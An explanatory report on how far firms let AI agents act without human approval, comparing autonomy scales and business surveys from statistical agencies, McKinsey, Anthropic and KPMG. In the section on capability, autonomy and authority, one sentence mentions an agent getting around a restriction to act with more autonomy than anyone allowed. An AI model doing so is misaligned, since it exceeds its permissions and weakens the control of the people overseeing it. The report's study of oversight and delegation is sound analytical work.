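# How Much Autonomous Authority Firms Give AI Agents, and How Fast It Is Growing

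## What giving an AI agent authority means

An AI agent is a software system that uses an AI model to take actions over several steps. It acts through tools, which are connections to other software that let it run code, edit files, query a database or send a message. An agent's delegated authority is the set of actions a company permits it to take without a person's prior approval. One company may require an employee to confirm every step, while another may let an agent pay refunds or change customer records all day without anyone reviewing the individual decisions. How much authority firms have delegated, and how fast they are adding to it, affects how much harm deployed agents could do. The best-known figures on business adoption of AI mostly measure other things.

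Those figures also conflict. In *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), the latest survey from the consultancy McKinsey, 40% of respondents from organizations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue say their organizations are scaling AI agents, which means extending them past the pilot stage, compared with 22% of respondents from smaller organizations. The US Census Bureau samples businesses of all sizes. Its working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) puts the share of firms using AI in a business function at 18% for November 2025 to January 2026, and a chart of the Census data in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows 24.6% by early October 2026. Taken literally, these figures mean that smaller organizations are scaling agents about as often as American businesses use AI at all. Different samples probably explain part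 of this, but the two surveys also measure different things, and neither shows what the agents may do without permission.

### Five things a survey can count

The word "adoption" covers at least five conditions that a firm might meet:

1. AI use: the firm used some AI technology in a stated period, whatever the technology did. The Census Bureau asks about this. Its question, which Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, reprints, long gave "virtual agents" as one example of AI beside machine learning and voice recognition, so a firm with an agent and a firm with a dictation program would both answer yes.
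2. Agent use: the firm has at least one system that takes actions through tools over several steps, if only in a trial.
3. Scaling: the firm has taken an agent past experiment and pilot and is expanding its use within at least one business function, such as IT or customer service.
4. Action without approval: the firm lets an agent carry out at least some actions that no person has confirmed beforehand.
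5. Consequential action without approval: the firm does so for actions that cost a lot when they go wrong, or that nobody can undo.

Fewer firms should meet each condition than meet the one above it. Scaling is a partial exception because it describes how widely an agent runs, while the two conditions below it describe what the agent may do. A three-person pilot in which the agent can act freely can therefore meet the last two conditions without meeting the scaling condition, and a count of scaled agents will miss it.

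A firm can meet one condition and miss the next. In McKinsey's survey, 40% of respondents from large organizations said that theirs were scaling agents, and about a third said that theirs were still experimenting with or piloting them. The second group uses agents but has not scaled them. For conditions further down the list, the answer may vary within a single firm. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study of how organizations use AI in software development, describes one that runs autonomous agents to reverse-engineer and modernize old systems but keeps people in charge of high-stakes decisions about architecture. In another, language models write code and review one another's code, while people still handle architecture. Asked whether their firm lets AI act without approval, a manager at either could fairly say yes or no, depending on which part of the work they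 had in mind.

The final condition may exclude more firms than any other. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic used its own Claude model to classify 998,481 tool calls, each a single action that a customer's agent took through software. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But that is a share of actions, not firms, and a firm meets the final condition if its agents regularly take even one kind of irreversible action unsupervised.

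### Capability, autonomy and authority

An AI agent's capability is what it could do alone, its autonomy is what it does alone in practice, and its authority is what its owner permits it to do alone. Much of the confusion about agents comes from mixing up these three. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a paper on supply chains, distinguishes authority, which determines the decisions an agent may make, from autonomy, which reflects how independently the agent makes them in practice.

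*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how ExxonMobil grades an agent twice, once for capability and once for the autonomy the company will allow. The autonomy scale has five levels. At "hands on", the lowest, a person calls the agent for each small task. At "instructions on", the agent only gives advice, and at "eyes on", it acts under supervision. At "mind on", people set goals and limits but do not approve individual actions. At "mind off", people set policy and the agent makes the decisions.

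One ExxonMobil agent looks for gaps in drilling sensor data, works out the cause and starts a job to fill them. It can chain these steps together towards a goal by itself, which would qualify it for "mind on". The company keeps it at "eyes on", with a supervisor approving consequential actions, because a badly run job can corrupt other data downstream. A second system answers questions about oil and gas wells for engineers, who have some 20,000 field reports a year to get through. It could execute tasks under supervision, but the company lets it only advise, because installing wrongly sized equipment down a well cannot be undone. These judgements depend heavily on whether an action can be reversed. Zheng and colleagues count a coding agent's commits to a source-control repository as reversible, but not an agent's control commands to a chemical process.

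Both systems come from Zheng and colleagues' employer, so they cannot show how common such restraint is. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to sit at the three lower levels, but they give no count. The cases do show that a firm can change an agent's authority without changing its capability. ExxonMobil could limit its data agent to giving advice, or restore its authority, without changing the model. Better models are therefore not in themselves evidence of more delegation.

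On this scale, "eyes on" covers both agents that need a person's consent for their actions and agents that act without consent, provided somebody can reverse or mitigate the result. Only the second kind meets the condition of acting without approval, so a firm's report that its agent runs at "eyes on" doesn't show whether the agent meets it.

An agent's autonomy can also differ from its authority. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks before each action by default, but a user can turn on auto-approve to let it act without asking. The agent may not use all the authority this gives it. Anthropic found that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it does so with auto-approve on, it acts with less autonomy than the user has allowed. An agent that gets around a restriction, by contrast, acts with more autonomy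 than anyone allowed.

### The Knight Institute levels

Scales of this sort are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment and to the car industry's levels of self-driving. For AI agents, it adopts five levels from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), an essay by Feng, McDonald and Zhang published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without user involvement, and it ranks agents by the role left to the user.

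An example shows how the levels differ when the model, tools and request stay the same and only the user's role changes. The user wants a research report that draws on literature and data about generative AI. At level 1, the user is an operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent for search queries, summaries or code completions. At level 2, the user is a collaborator, who drafts a plan and divides the tasks with the agent, and can take over the agent's share at any time. At level 3, the user is a consultant. The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for preferences and expert opinion. The user can pause the agent and request changes but may not be able to take direct control.

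At level 4 the user is an approver, who hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password, or reaches an action that requires consent. The user may list such actions in advance. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch. One version of the essay has a table of example systems that places OpenAI's Operator at level 2, the coding agent Devin at level 4, and The AI Scientist, an automated research system, at level 5, based on their public releases as of June 2025.

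The essay therefore makes its main claim, that autonomy is a design decision developers can make separately from capability. A capable agent that has to consult its user before every action has little autonomy. A program that can only call a calculator has a great deal of autonomy if it runs all day in the background with nobody watching. Feng, McDonald and Zhang use a separate word, agency, for the capacity to form and carry out an intention. A short list of tools restricts agency, so the calculator program has low agency and high autonomy.

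The claim holds up well as a statement about what developers can do, and ExxonMobil's two agents support it, but capability may still limit autonomy. Zheng and colleagues assign each grade of capability a highest permissible level of autonomy. A simple tool that gives results on request can never rise above "hands on", which seems to rule out the calculator left running all day. Yet they also write that a firm may give a less capable system more freedom within a tightly constrained scope, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed maximum. The essay's view seems better for narrow tasks, where a weak system can run alone because there is little for it to get wrong.

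Anthropic treats an agent's autonomy in a deployment as the result of the model's behaviour, the user's supervision and the product's design, so the developer does not determine it alone. The same version of Claude Code can require one user to approve every command and let another run them all without approval. A researcher who knows only which products a firm has bought therefore cannot tell how much authority the firm has delegated.

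The levels also do not line up with the five counts. A level 2 agent already does its share of the tasks without anyone confirming each step, so unapproved action begins well below level 4, the approver level. The essay allows the user to be another AI system, so an agent whose approver is a second agent sits at level 4 even if no person sees anything. This is a problem for anyone using the levels to gauge human control, because some firms already have language models review the work of other language models. For delegated authority, as defined above, only a person's approval counts.

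Feng, McDonald and Zhang also propose a way to measure an agent's level. An evaluator runs the agent alone on a set of tasks and, if it fails, adds user involvement round by round until it passes a chosen threshold. The result is the least help the agent needs to pass. This is closer to a measure of capability than of permission, because a firm may require far more involvement than the agent needs.

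### Hard cases

Five examples test the definitions. The entries for scaling depend on how widely the firm runs the system, which the examples leave open.

| Case | AI use | Agent use | Scaling | Action without approval | Consequential action without approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that searches the web | Yes | No, if it makes one look-up per answer | No | No | No |
| Coding agent that needs consent for every command | Yes | Yes | If past the pilot | No | No |
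| Refund bot with a spending limit | Yes | Yes | If past the pilot | Yes, below the limit | Yes, though each payment is small |
| Credit decision by fixed rule | No | No | No | No | No |
| Coding agent left overnight in an isolated environment | Yes | Yes | If past the pilot | Yes | No, while the isolation holds |

A chatbot that looks something up before it answers is arguably already an agent under Anthropic's definition, an AI system with tools that allow it to take actions. McKinsey's definition, from Tinkoff and colleagues, is narrower. They list chatbots separately and define agents as systems "capable of autonomously planning and executing multiple steps in a workflow", which excludes a chatbot that does a single look-up. The narrower definition is more useful here, since the wider one would count almost any office whose chatbot can search as an agent user. However, "capable of" describes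 what the software can do, not what the firm lets it do. The distinction between chatbots and agents is less clear for research products that plan a task, run dozens of searches and write up the result. They take several steps and nobody approves each search, so they belong under agent use and action without approval. They do not belong in the final column, because reading public web pages leaves nothing to undo.

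The coding agent that asks before every command may plan a whole change to a program, but it runs nothing until the programmer agrees. A company could use thousands of these agents and delegate almost no authority. The Knight levels fit this case badly, because the agent does the planning, as at level 3, while the user can veto each action, which is tighter control than level 4 requires. The table also doesn't show whether people review actions carefully before approving them. A programmer who clicks "yes" two hundred times a day may well stop reading, and Feng, McDonald and Zhang list such rubber-stamping among the open problems of the approver role. They add that if an agent needs only a single easy approval to produce a risky result, its risks are similar to those of an agent that needs no approval. A manager could therefore truthfully tell a surveyor that people approve every action,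 even though the approvals might do little to prevent harm.

Suppose a shop's customer-service bot reads a complaint, looks up the order and pays refunds of up to $50, passing anything larger to an employee. In the Knight scheme this is a level 4 agent, because the firm chose in advance when approval is needed. The bot acts without approval on refunds within the limit. Whether those refunds are consequential depends on whether one goes by their size or by how hard they are to reverse. Fifty dollars is a small amount, but the shop will rarely get it back, and Anthropic counts even an email to a customer as irreversible, so by that standard the bot meets the final condition. The limit also applies to each refund and not to the total, so a thousand mistaken refunds could cost up to $50,000 unless the shop had also set a daily cap. A yes in the final column is therefore hard to interpret without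 the size of the limit and the number of payments.

The lender is the opposite case. Its software rejects every applicant whose income falls below a figure that a committee set years ago. No person looks at the application, and the result can matter a great deal to the applicant, but the process involves no AI and no agent, so it meets none of the five conditions. If the software used a score computed by a machine-learning model, it would meet only the first. Both versions are usually called automated decision-making, which covers decisions that a tool or system makes without human involvement, whether or not it is an AI agent. A survey that asks firms about automated decisions will count the lender and may miss the coding agents entirely, so its results are not firm evidence of how much authority agents have.

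The last case is a programmer who gives a coding agent a task in the evening, in a copy of the project isolated from the company's live systems, and reads the result in the morning. Overnight, the agent comes close to level 5. The essay on the levels accepts that developers may be justified in building such an agent where a closed environment keeps its actions from affecting the outside world. The agent has wide authority over things that matter little, since the programmer can throw the whole copy away. But the "no" in the final column depends entirely on the isolation and the morning review. It would become a "yes" if the environment also held a working password for the customer database, or if the agent could publish its changes before anyone read them. The firm would still give the same answer if asked whether it uses coding agents.

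## AI use as statistical agencies measure it

Statistical agencies survey large samples and publish their questions, so their figures are the best evidence on how many firms could be running AI agents. But the headline figures from the American, British, European and Canadian agencies all measure AI use, the broadest of the five conditions.

### How the Census Bureau's survey works

The main American source is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which the US Census Bureau has run since 2022. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026) describes a sample of about 1.2 million businesses, split into six panels of roughly 200,000. The Bureau contacts one panel every two weeks, so it reaches each business every 12 weeks for a year. It then draws a new sample and does not survey the old one for at least another year.

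The Business Trends and Outlook Survey covers American businesses with paid employees and receipts of at least $1,000. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) lists farms, railroads, the postal service, investment funds, religious organizations and public administration among the exclusions. The survey also leaves out freelancers with no staff, however many AI agents they run.

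In each round the Bureau asks whether the business used AI "in any of its business functions" over the last two weeks. It adopted that phrase in November 2025, replacing a narrower one about producing goods or services. Respondents can answer yes, no or do not know, and a second question covers the next six months. They give one answer for all of a company's domestic locations, subsidiaries and divisions, so a retailer with one AI tool in its marketing team and a bank with AI in every department both answer yes.

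The Bureau calculates the published share by dividing the total weight of the businesses that said yes by the total weight of all that answered the question, including those that did not know. In North Carolina, 18.9% of businesses said yes, 70.7% said no and 10.4% did not know, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. Excluding the businesses that did not know would raise the state's figure to about 21%.

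A bigger worry is that answering is voluntary, and only about one business in ten replied in the winter of 2025–26. To compensate, the Bureau groups firms by state, sector and size, and gives more weight to respondents from the groups that replied least. This works if the firms that reply resemble the firms in their group that don't. But the groups are broad. There are only three size classes, and the largest includes every firm with 20 or more employees, from a 25-person workshop to a company with thousands of staff.

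If AI users were 1.5 times as likely as non-users to reply, a published figure of 18% would correspond to a true share of about 13%. If they were a third less likely, the true share would be about 25%. Nobody knows whether this bias exists or which direction it would run. A bigger sample would not remove it, and the Bureau warns that its standard errors cover only sampling error.

### The 2025–26 AI supplement

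The Bureau has twice added a longer set of AI questions to the survey. The second set ran from 17 November 2025 to 8 February 2026, long enough for every panel to receive it once, and about 117,000 businesses replied. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a working paper by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, found that 18% of firms used AI and 22% expected to use it within six months. When firms are weighted by number of employees, the share using AI rises to 32%, because large firms use it more. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the share using AI was 50% to 60%.

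Most of these firms (57%) used AI in three or fewer of the 15 business functions the Bureau listed. The most common functions were sales and marketing (52% of users), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%), while distribution, production and sourcing were the least common.

The Bureau also asked what employees did with AI, whether or not the firm had formally adopted it. Employees used AI for at least one work task in 23% of firms, compared with the 18% of firms that reported using AI. Some of the gap could arise because the question about employees covers six months and the other covers two weeks. Among firms whose employees used generative AI, 85% reported using it for writing or editing, 50% for searching for information or technical help, and 47% for analysing documents. In all of these uses, the AI typically produces something for a person to read. Coding, where an agent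 is much more likely to act on its own, was rarer overall, though the NC Department of Commerce puts it at 34% of generative AI users in the information sector.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 66% of AI-using firms used it only to augment tasks, meaning to help employees with work they still do. This figure looks like a measure of delegation. The Bureau had asked firms to tick every effect that applied: AI performed a task previously done by an employee, AI supplemented or enhanced an employee's task, AI introduced a new task, or none of these.

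The NC Department of Commerce, using the same national data, reports that 51.5% of AI-using businesses ticked "none of the above" in the list of effects. That figure and the 66% add up to more than 100%, so they can't be shares of the same group. They are consistent if the 66% is a share of the firms that reported at least one effect, a little under half of all users. On that reading, about a third of AI-using firms used it only to augment employees' work. Of all AI-using firms, 10.1% had replaced an employee's task, and 71% of those had replaced only a small number of tasks. If roughly a fifth of firms use AI, about 2% of American employers had replaced a task with it.

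### What the Bureau did not ask

The supplement's questionnaire, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025), has 13 questions on AI. They cover present and expected use, the business functions involved, the effects on tasks, software and employment, the changes a firm made to use AI, what its employees did with it, and why a firm had no plans for it. None is about AI agents or whether a person approves or checks what the AI does. The word "agents" appears only in the example "virtual agents".

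The survey questions about tasks come closest to measuring autonomy, but they record who used to do the work and not who checks it now. A software company whose programmers leave coding agents running overnight would tick "supplement or enhance", because the agents help with work the programmers still do. A law office that has replaced a typist with dictation software would tick the box for a task previously done by an employee, although the software only turns speech into text. The software company has delegated far more authority than the law office, but the answers suggest the reverse. The 66% figure therefore doesn't show that two-thirds of AI-using firms keep a person in control.

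The supplement's question about jobs doesn't measure agents' authority either. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that 2.3% of respondents said AI had increased their total employment, 2.0% said it had decreased it, and 95.7% said it had made no difference. Two years earlier, the figures were 2.8%, 2.6% and 94.6%. A firm can let an agent issue refunds unsupervised and still keep everyone on its payroll, so stable employment isn't evidence that firms have withheld authority from agents.

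The next round seems unlikely to fill the gap. In September 2026 the Bureau asked for comments on a plan to repeat the supplement with minor changes and to move three AI questions into the regular survey. Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026) lists their topics as generative AI use, the effect on total employees and the effect on new employees. The Bureau is also considering other AI topics for later rounds, and these could include agents.

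### The latest American readings

The regular survey has continued since the supplement, and the share of firms using AI has risen by about half. Kent Applied, a consultancy that republishes the Bureau's fortnightly figures, lists 17.3% for the fortnight ending 16 November 2025, 19.8% for 19 April 2026, 24.6% for 4 October and 25.0% for 1 November 2026, the latest in its series. Growth sped up over the year, from about two and a half points in the first five months to nearly five in the next five and a half.

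Kent Applied and the U.S. Census Bureau date the same readings differently. Kent Applied uses the end of the two weeks that the question covers, while the Bureau's summary, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), uses the end of the two weeks in which the Bureau collected the answers. The 19.8% reading that the Bureau dates 3 May is the same one that Kent Applied dates 19 April.

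Small firms account for much of the recent rise. In its spring summary, the Bureau found no significant change since December among firms with fewer than 20 employees, and less than 20% of those with four or fewer used AI. By early October, 23.3% of these smallest firms used AI, averaged over six surveys, according to figures Willison charted from the Bureau's data. The rate was 21.1% for firms with 5 to 9 employees and 40.7% for those with 250 or more.

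On 19 October 2026 the Bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI", explaining that this was formerly called AI. It made the change because of a presidential executive order on the term. The reading was 24.6% just before the change, and the two most recent readings, taken since, were 24.2% and 25.0%. The new wording seems to have had little effect, since readings have moved further from one fortnight to the next under constant wording, as when the share fell from 18.9% to 17.5% around the start of February.

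The latest figure, 25%, should also be a rough upper limit on the share of American employers with an agent at work. The figure may be too low because employees sometimes use AI at firms that have not adopted it, and whoever fills in the form may not know that a programmer runs a coding agent on a personal subscription. Managers who answer "do not know" also lower the figure. Even so, unless hidden use is very common, most American employers have no agent.

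### Britain, the EU and Canada

The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) runs a voluntary fortnightly survey of businesses. In the wave of 15 to 28 June 2026, 35% of businesses with ten or more employees reported using at least one AI technology, up from about 12% in September 2023. The wave drew 38,637 responses, a response rate of 26.7%. The ONS gives firms a list of AI technologies and counts a firm as a user if it ticks any of them. The most common were large language models (18% of firms), visual content creation (16%) and machine learning for data processing (12%). The list has no separate category for agents, so a firm using a coding agent would presumably tick large language models.

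More firms use AI, but those that do are not using it much more deeply. The average number of listed technologies per AI-using firm grew from about 1.4 to 1.6 in almost three years. In June the ONS asked for the first time how extensively firms used AI. Of users with ten or more employees, 10% said extensively, which is about 3.5% of all firms of that size. Firms with 250 or more employees were no more likely to say so (9% of users), but they were much more likely to be unsure, possibly because one person in a large company may not know how much AI the rest of it uses.

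Like scaling, "extensively" describes how widely a firm uses AI, not how freely the AI acts. A separate government survey, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), covers responsible use and company policies on AI. The ONS is exploring measures that would include agentic workflows.

The British figure leaves out finance and insurance firms, which are among the heaviest users of AI in other countries. In the spring, 33.9% of American firms in the sector used it, against 19.8% of firms overall. Including them would probably raise the British share, though perhaps not by much, since finance firms are a small part of the total. The ONS also excludes agriculture, energy supply, public administration and publicly provided health and education.

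The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency. In 2025, 20% of EU businesses with ten or more employees used AI, up 6.5 percentage points in a year and from 7.7% in 2021. At that pace, use in 2026 is probably higher than 20%. The 2025 share ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. The most common use was analysing written language (11.8% of businesses), followed by creating images, video or audio (9.5%).

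Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) puts AI use at 19.2% of businesses in the second quarter of 2026, up from 12.2% a year earlier and 6.1% two years earlier. The survey received 9,251 responses from a sample of 21,105, a much higher response rate than the American survey's. Another 40.0% of businesses said AI was not relevant to them.

| Source | Share using AI | Firms covered | Period | What firms were asked | Mention of agents |
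|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: BTOS, as listed by Kent Applied | 25.0% | Businesses with employees, any size; no farms or public administration | Two weeks to 1 November 2026 | Use of AI in any business function | "Virtual agents" among the examples |
| UK: ONS | 35% | Ten or more employees; no finance, agriculture or public administration | Survey of 15–28 June 2026 | Use of any technology on a list | None among the technologies reported |
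| EU: Eurostat, in The Brussels Times | 20% | Ten or more employees | 2025 | Use of AI technologies, by type of activity | None among the activities reported |
| Canada: Statistics Canada | 19.2% | Businesses with employees, any size | 12 months before a survey in April and May 2026 | Use of AI to produce goods or deliver services | "Virtual agents or chat bots", one category |

These percentages can't be used to rank countries. Canada's figure is close to the American one for the same spring, but the survey questions differ in two ways that affect the comparison in opposite directions. A firm that tried AI once last summer and gave up counts as a user in Canada but not in the US. A firm that uses AI only to draft internal emails probably counts in the US but not in Canada, since it isn't using AI to produce goods or deliver services.

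Britain's lead over the US is harder to explain, but it probably comes from the ONS's list. A manager who says no to a general question about AI may remember the image generator on seeing "visual content creation". Leaving out very small firms accounts for little of the lead, because the ONS finds that 28% of firms with fewer than ten employees use AI, which is also above the American figures for firms of that size. Excluding finance should lower the British number. Research by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, which the ONS cites, found that 43% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs in early 2026, compared with about 36% of British workers, so it would be odd for British firms to be so far ahead. If the list does explain the lead, the form of the question can change the result by several percentage points, which is more than many of the yearly changes that people cite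 as news.

### "Virtual agents"

Two of the four agencies use the word "agents", which readers could easily mistake for a reference to AI agents. In customer-service software, a virtual agent is a program that answers customers' questions by text or voice in place of a human agent at a call centre. Most are chatbots, and the term was in use well before language models could run code or operate other software.

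The agencies' categories suggest this meaning. Statistics Canada puts "virtual agents or chat bots" in a single category. So does *Proposed Supplement Questions*, a draft for the Census Bureau's AI supplement of 2023–24. The wording the Bureau adopted in October 2026 gives the example "virtual SI agents for customer service", which narrows the term further.

In Canada, 28.2% of businesses using AI used virtual agents or chatbots, up from 24.8% a year earlier. As a share of all businesses, that is a rise from about 3.0% to 5.4%. A shop with a question-and-answer bot on its website counts the same in this category as one that lets software manage its stock, so the figures don't establish that the use of AI agents nearly doubled.

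The category isn't an upper limit on agent use either, because it misses many agents. It correctly counts virtual agents that act, like the shop's refund bot. But a coding agent is neither a chatbot nor a virtual agent in the call-centre sense, and a software firm would more likely report it under large language models (24.8% of Canadian users) or not at all. Since the category also includes many systems that are not agents, we can't tell from the published figures whether it overstates or understates agent use.

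Another Canadian category, "decision making systems based on AI", sounds closer to delegated authority. It grew from 5.7% to 13.7% of AI-using businesses, or from about 0.7% to 2.6% of all businesses. The growth could reflect delegation, but the label would fit a program that recommends a price to a manager as well as one that sets the price.

Respondents also may not use the technical labels consistently. In the same survey, 13.1% of AI-using businesses reported deep learning but only 2.3% reported neural networks, although deep learning consists of training neural networks. Managers seem to tick the terms they recognize, so a tick beside "virtual agents" may mean little more than that the firm's supplier used the term.

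## Agent adoption as consultancies and vendors measure it

Consultancies and AI companies survey firms about agents, and the adoption rates they publish range from under 4% to 88%, depending on who answered and what the sponsor counted as adoption.

### McKinsey's 2026 survey

McKinsey's annual survey is the most useful of these because the firm publishes its definition of an agent and splits the results by size of organization. Tinkoff and colleagues surveyed 1,719 people online between 4 May and 8 June 2026. The respondents come from 97 countries and work at every level, and 36% belong to organizations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Of those who use AI in their own jobs, 44% hold a C-level post such as chief executive. McKinsey does not explain how it recruits people, but 552 of the respondents had also answered in 2025, so it probably invites many of them from a standing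 list.

McKinsey weights the answers by each country's share of world GDP, to adjust for differences in response rates. Since the US produces about a quarter of the world's output, American answers would count for about a quarter of the result even if Americans made up only a tenth of the respondents. The weighting does nothing about company size. Billion-dollar organizations supply over a third of the answers but are a tiny fraction of the world's businesses, so an overall percentage depends heavily on the mix of respondents. The split by size is more informative:

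| Stage of agent use | Over $1 billion, 2025 | Over $1 billion, 2026 | Smaller, 2025 | Smaller, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | 27% | 40% | 21% | 22% |
| Experimenting or piloting | 43% | 33% | 37% | 37% |
| No use of agents | 30% | 27% | 42% | 41% |

The rise from 27% to 40% is too large to be chance, given 595 respondents from large organizations in 2026 and probably a similar number the year before. But the share of large organizations with any agents rose only from 70% to 73%, so nearly all the growth came from organizations that already had agents and moved them past the trial stage. Almost nothing changed among smaller organizations, a group that includes every organization with less than $1 billion in revenue, from ten-person firms to companies with $900 million.

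Agents are also less widespread inside these organizations than one might infer from the 40%. McKinsey asked about 11 business functions separately, and no more than 12% of all respondents reported scaling agents in any one of them. Scaling was most common in IT, knowledge management and software engineering. Different organizations scale agents in different functions. Roughly 29% of all respondents report scaling somewhere, and the shares for the 11 functions add up to 84 points, so the average organization that scales agents does so in about three functions. Technology companies are well ahead in software engineering, at 31%. Some of the other industry samples are very small, such as insurance, where one of the 44 respondents moves the result by more than two points.

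Under the definition in McKinsey's survey question, software is an agent if it is "capable of autonomously planning" and carrying out several steps, whatever the firm permits it to do. Suppose two banks buy the same agent to chase late payments. One has an employee approve each letter, while the other lets the agent send letters and agree new payment dates alone. If both extend the agent from one branch to fifty, both are scaling it. If the first bank later drops the approval step, it has delegated much more authority, but its answer to McKinsey would stay the same. The 13-point rise therefore shows that large organizations are running agents more widely, but not whether they have relaxed their controls.

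*The state of AI in 2025* (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025), the previous edition, had 1,993 respondents from 105 countries. It found that 23% were scaling agents and another 39% were experimenting with or piloting them, for a total of 62%, the figure in the key findings. The same total for 2026, with the two size groups combined, is about 64%, so this broader measure shows almost no growth. In 2025, most of those scaling agents did so in only one or two functions.

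A change in wording may have distorted the comparison between the two years. The 2025 report describes agents in nearly the same words as the 2026 question, but without "autonomously". If McKinsey's 2025 question also lacked that word, some respondents may have stopped counting simpler tools in 2026, and the real rise would be larger than 13 points. Tinkoff and colleagues note in a footnote to their employment results that the two samples are similar enough to compare and that the 552 people who answered in both years showed the same pattern as the full sample.

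### Anthropic's survey of technical leaders

In late 2025, Anthropic and the research firm Material surveyed more than 500 technical leaders in the United States, including engineering leaders and IT executives, at companies ranging from start-ups to large enterprises. Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits when companies believe their competitors already use them.

According to Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, 57% of organizations deploy agents for multi-stage workflows, including 16% whose agents handle processes that span several teams. For coding, 86% deploy agents on production code, and 42% trust agents to lead development work with human oversight. That last figure comes closest to measuring authority, but "human oversight" could mean that an engineer reads every line or that a manager skims a weekly summary.

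The one-paragraph methodology page omits how Material found the respondents, how many people declined, and the wording of the questions. These omissions could matter because an engineering leader who has deployed agents is more likely to agree to a survey about agents than one who has not. Companies with no technical leader, including most restaurants and building firms, could not take part.

McKinsey's results suggest that measured adoption depends heavily on the sample and the question. About six months after Anthropic's survey, only about two in ten of McKinsey's respondents, and 31% of those at large organizations, said their organizations were scaling coding agents. Some of the gap comes from the wording, since a company where one team ships code written by an agent is deploying agents on production code but may not be scaling them. But the wording alone is unlikely to explain a gap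 of more than 60 points, so Material's respondents probably work at companies that are unusually keen on agents.

### KPMG's quarterly figures

KPMG, the audit, tax and advisory firm, runs a quarterly survey of American executives at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. It also earns money from the technology it asks about. It has its own multi-agent platform, KPMG Workbench, and an alliance with Google Cloud to support AI products. Its survey announcements give the number of respondents and the dates, but not how it recruits them.

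KPMG's *AI Quarterly Q2 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026), published in June with 204 respondents, put "AI agent deployment" at 53%. That total combines the 29% of organizations that were scaling agents across multiple functions, the 18% that were orchestrating several agents across workflows, and the 6% that were developing or implementing multi-agent systems. It excludes the 35% that were piloting agents, which makes it narrower than the 62% in McKinsey's 2025 report, but it includes organizations still building a system that may not have done any work yet. For the previous quarter, the same three answers add up to only 48%, although KPMG reported 55%, so that total must have included something else.

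The figures over time are harder to believe. CIO Dive, a trade publication, put deployment at 11% in the first quarter of 2025 and 33% in the second. KPMG then reported 42% for the third quarter, 26% for the fourth, and 54% for the first quarter of 2026. Companies with billions in revenue don't generally remove agents and reinstall them within six months. The third- and fourth-quarter surveys had 130 respondents each. If both had been random samples of the same companies, a difference of 16 points or more would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Either the mix of respondents changed or respondents understood the question differently.

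KPMG favours the second explanation. Its *AI at Scale* (2026), which announced the fall to 26%, said that the number did not match what the firm saw among leading companies. Steve Chase, KPMG's vice chair for AI, said that executives had adopted "more sophisticated definitions of what constitutes a true agent". He may be right, but if a change in what people mean by "agent" can cut the figure by 16 points in one quarter, a similar change could also account for much of a rise. Other answers also changed sharply that quarter, with the share of organizations that had changed their entry-level hiring because of agents rising from 18% to 64%.

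KPMG's later account of the trend leaves out the fall. *Investment and AI Agent Deployment Surge as Execution Becomes the Differentiator* (2026) reports a rise from 12% to 33% to 54%, and it dates the first two figures to 2024 instead of 2025. Accounting Today had earlier covered the survey with the 26% figure under the headline *Agentic AI deployments more than doubled over 2025*. The headline is accurate, since 26% is more than twice 11%, but it doesn't show that deployment had just dropped by more than a third.

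The industry results are just as unstable. According to KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026), the share of about 100 asset managers and private equity firms deploying agents rose from 24% at the end of 2025 to 39% in early 2026, then fell to 19% in the spring. These quarterly changes are not good evidence of how fast agent use is growing.

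In the third quarter of 2026, the latest measured, 62% of these large companies were "deploying or developing" agents, up from 53%, according to *AI Agents Enterprise Adoption Hits 62%, KPMG Survey* (Blake, 2026). Blake's headline shortens this to "deploying", though the figure includes companies still developing agents. Blake also reports that multi-agent systems have reached 25%, up from 6% across 2025. In the spring, KPMG had already found 18% of companies orchestrating several agents and 6% building multi-agent systems. If the 25% covers both groups, the share has barely changed since then.

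KPMG presented a much higher figure in a global technology report at a trade fair in Shanghai on 24 June 2026, the day its American arm announced the 53%. 新浪网 (Sina)'s *报告：88%的受访企业表示已将代理式AI融入系统之中* (2026) reports that 88% of companies said they had integrated agentic AI into their systems, in a survey of 2,500 technology executives in 27 countries. Technology executives probably know of more agents than other leaders do, and "integrated into systems" is a looser test than scaling.

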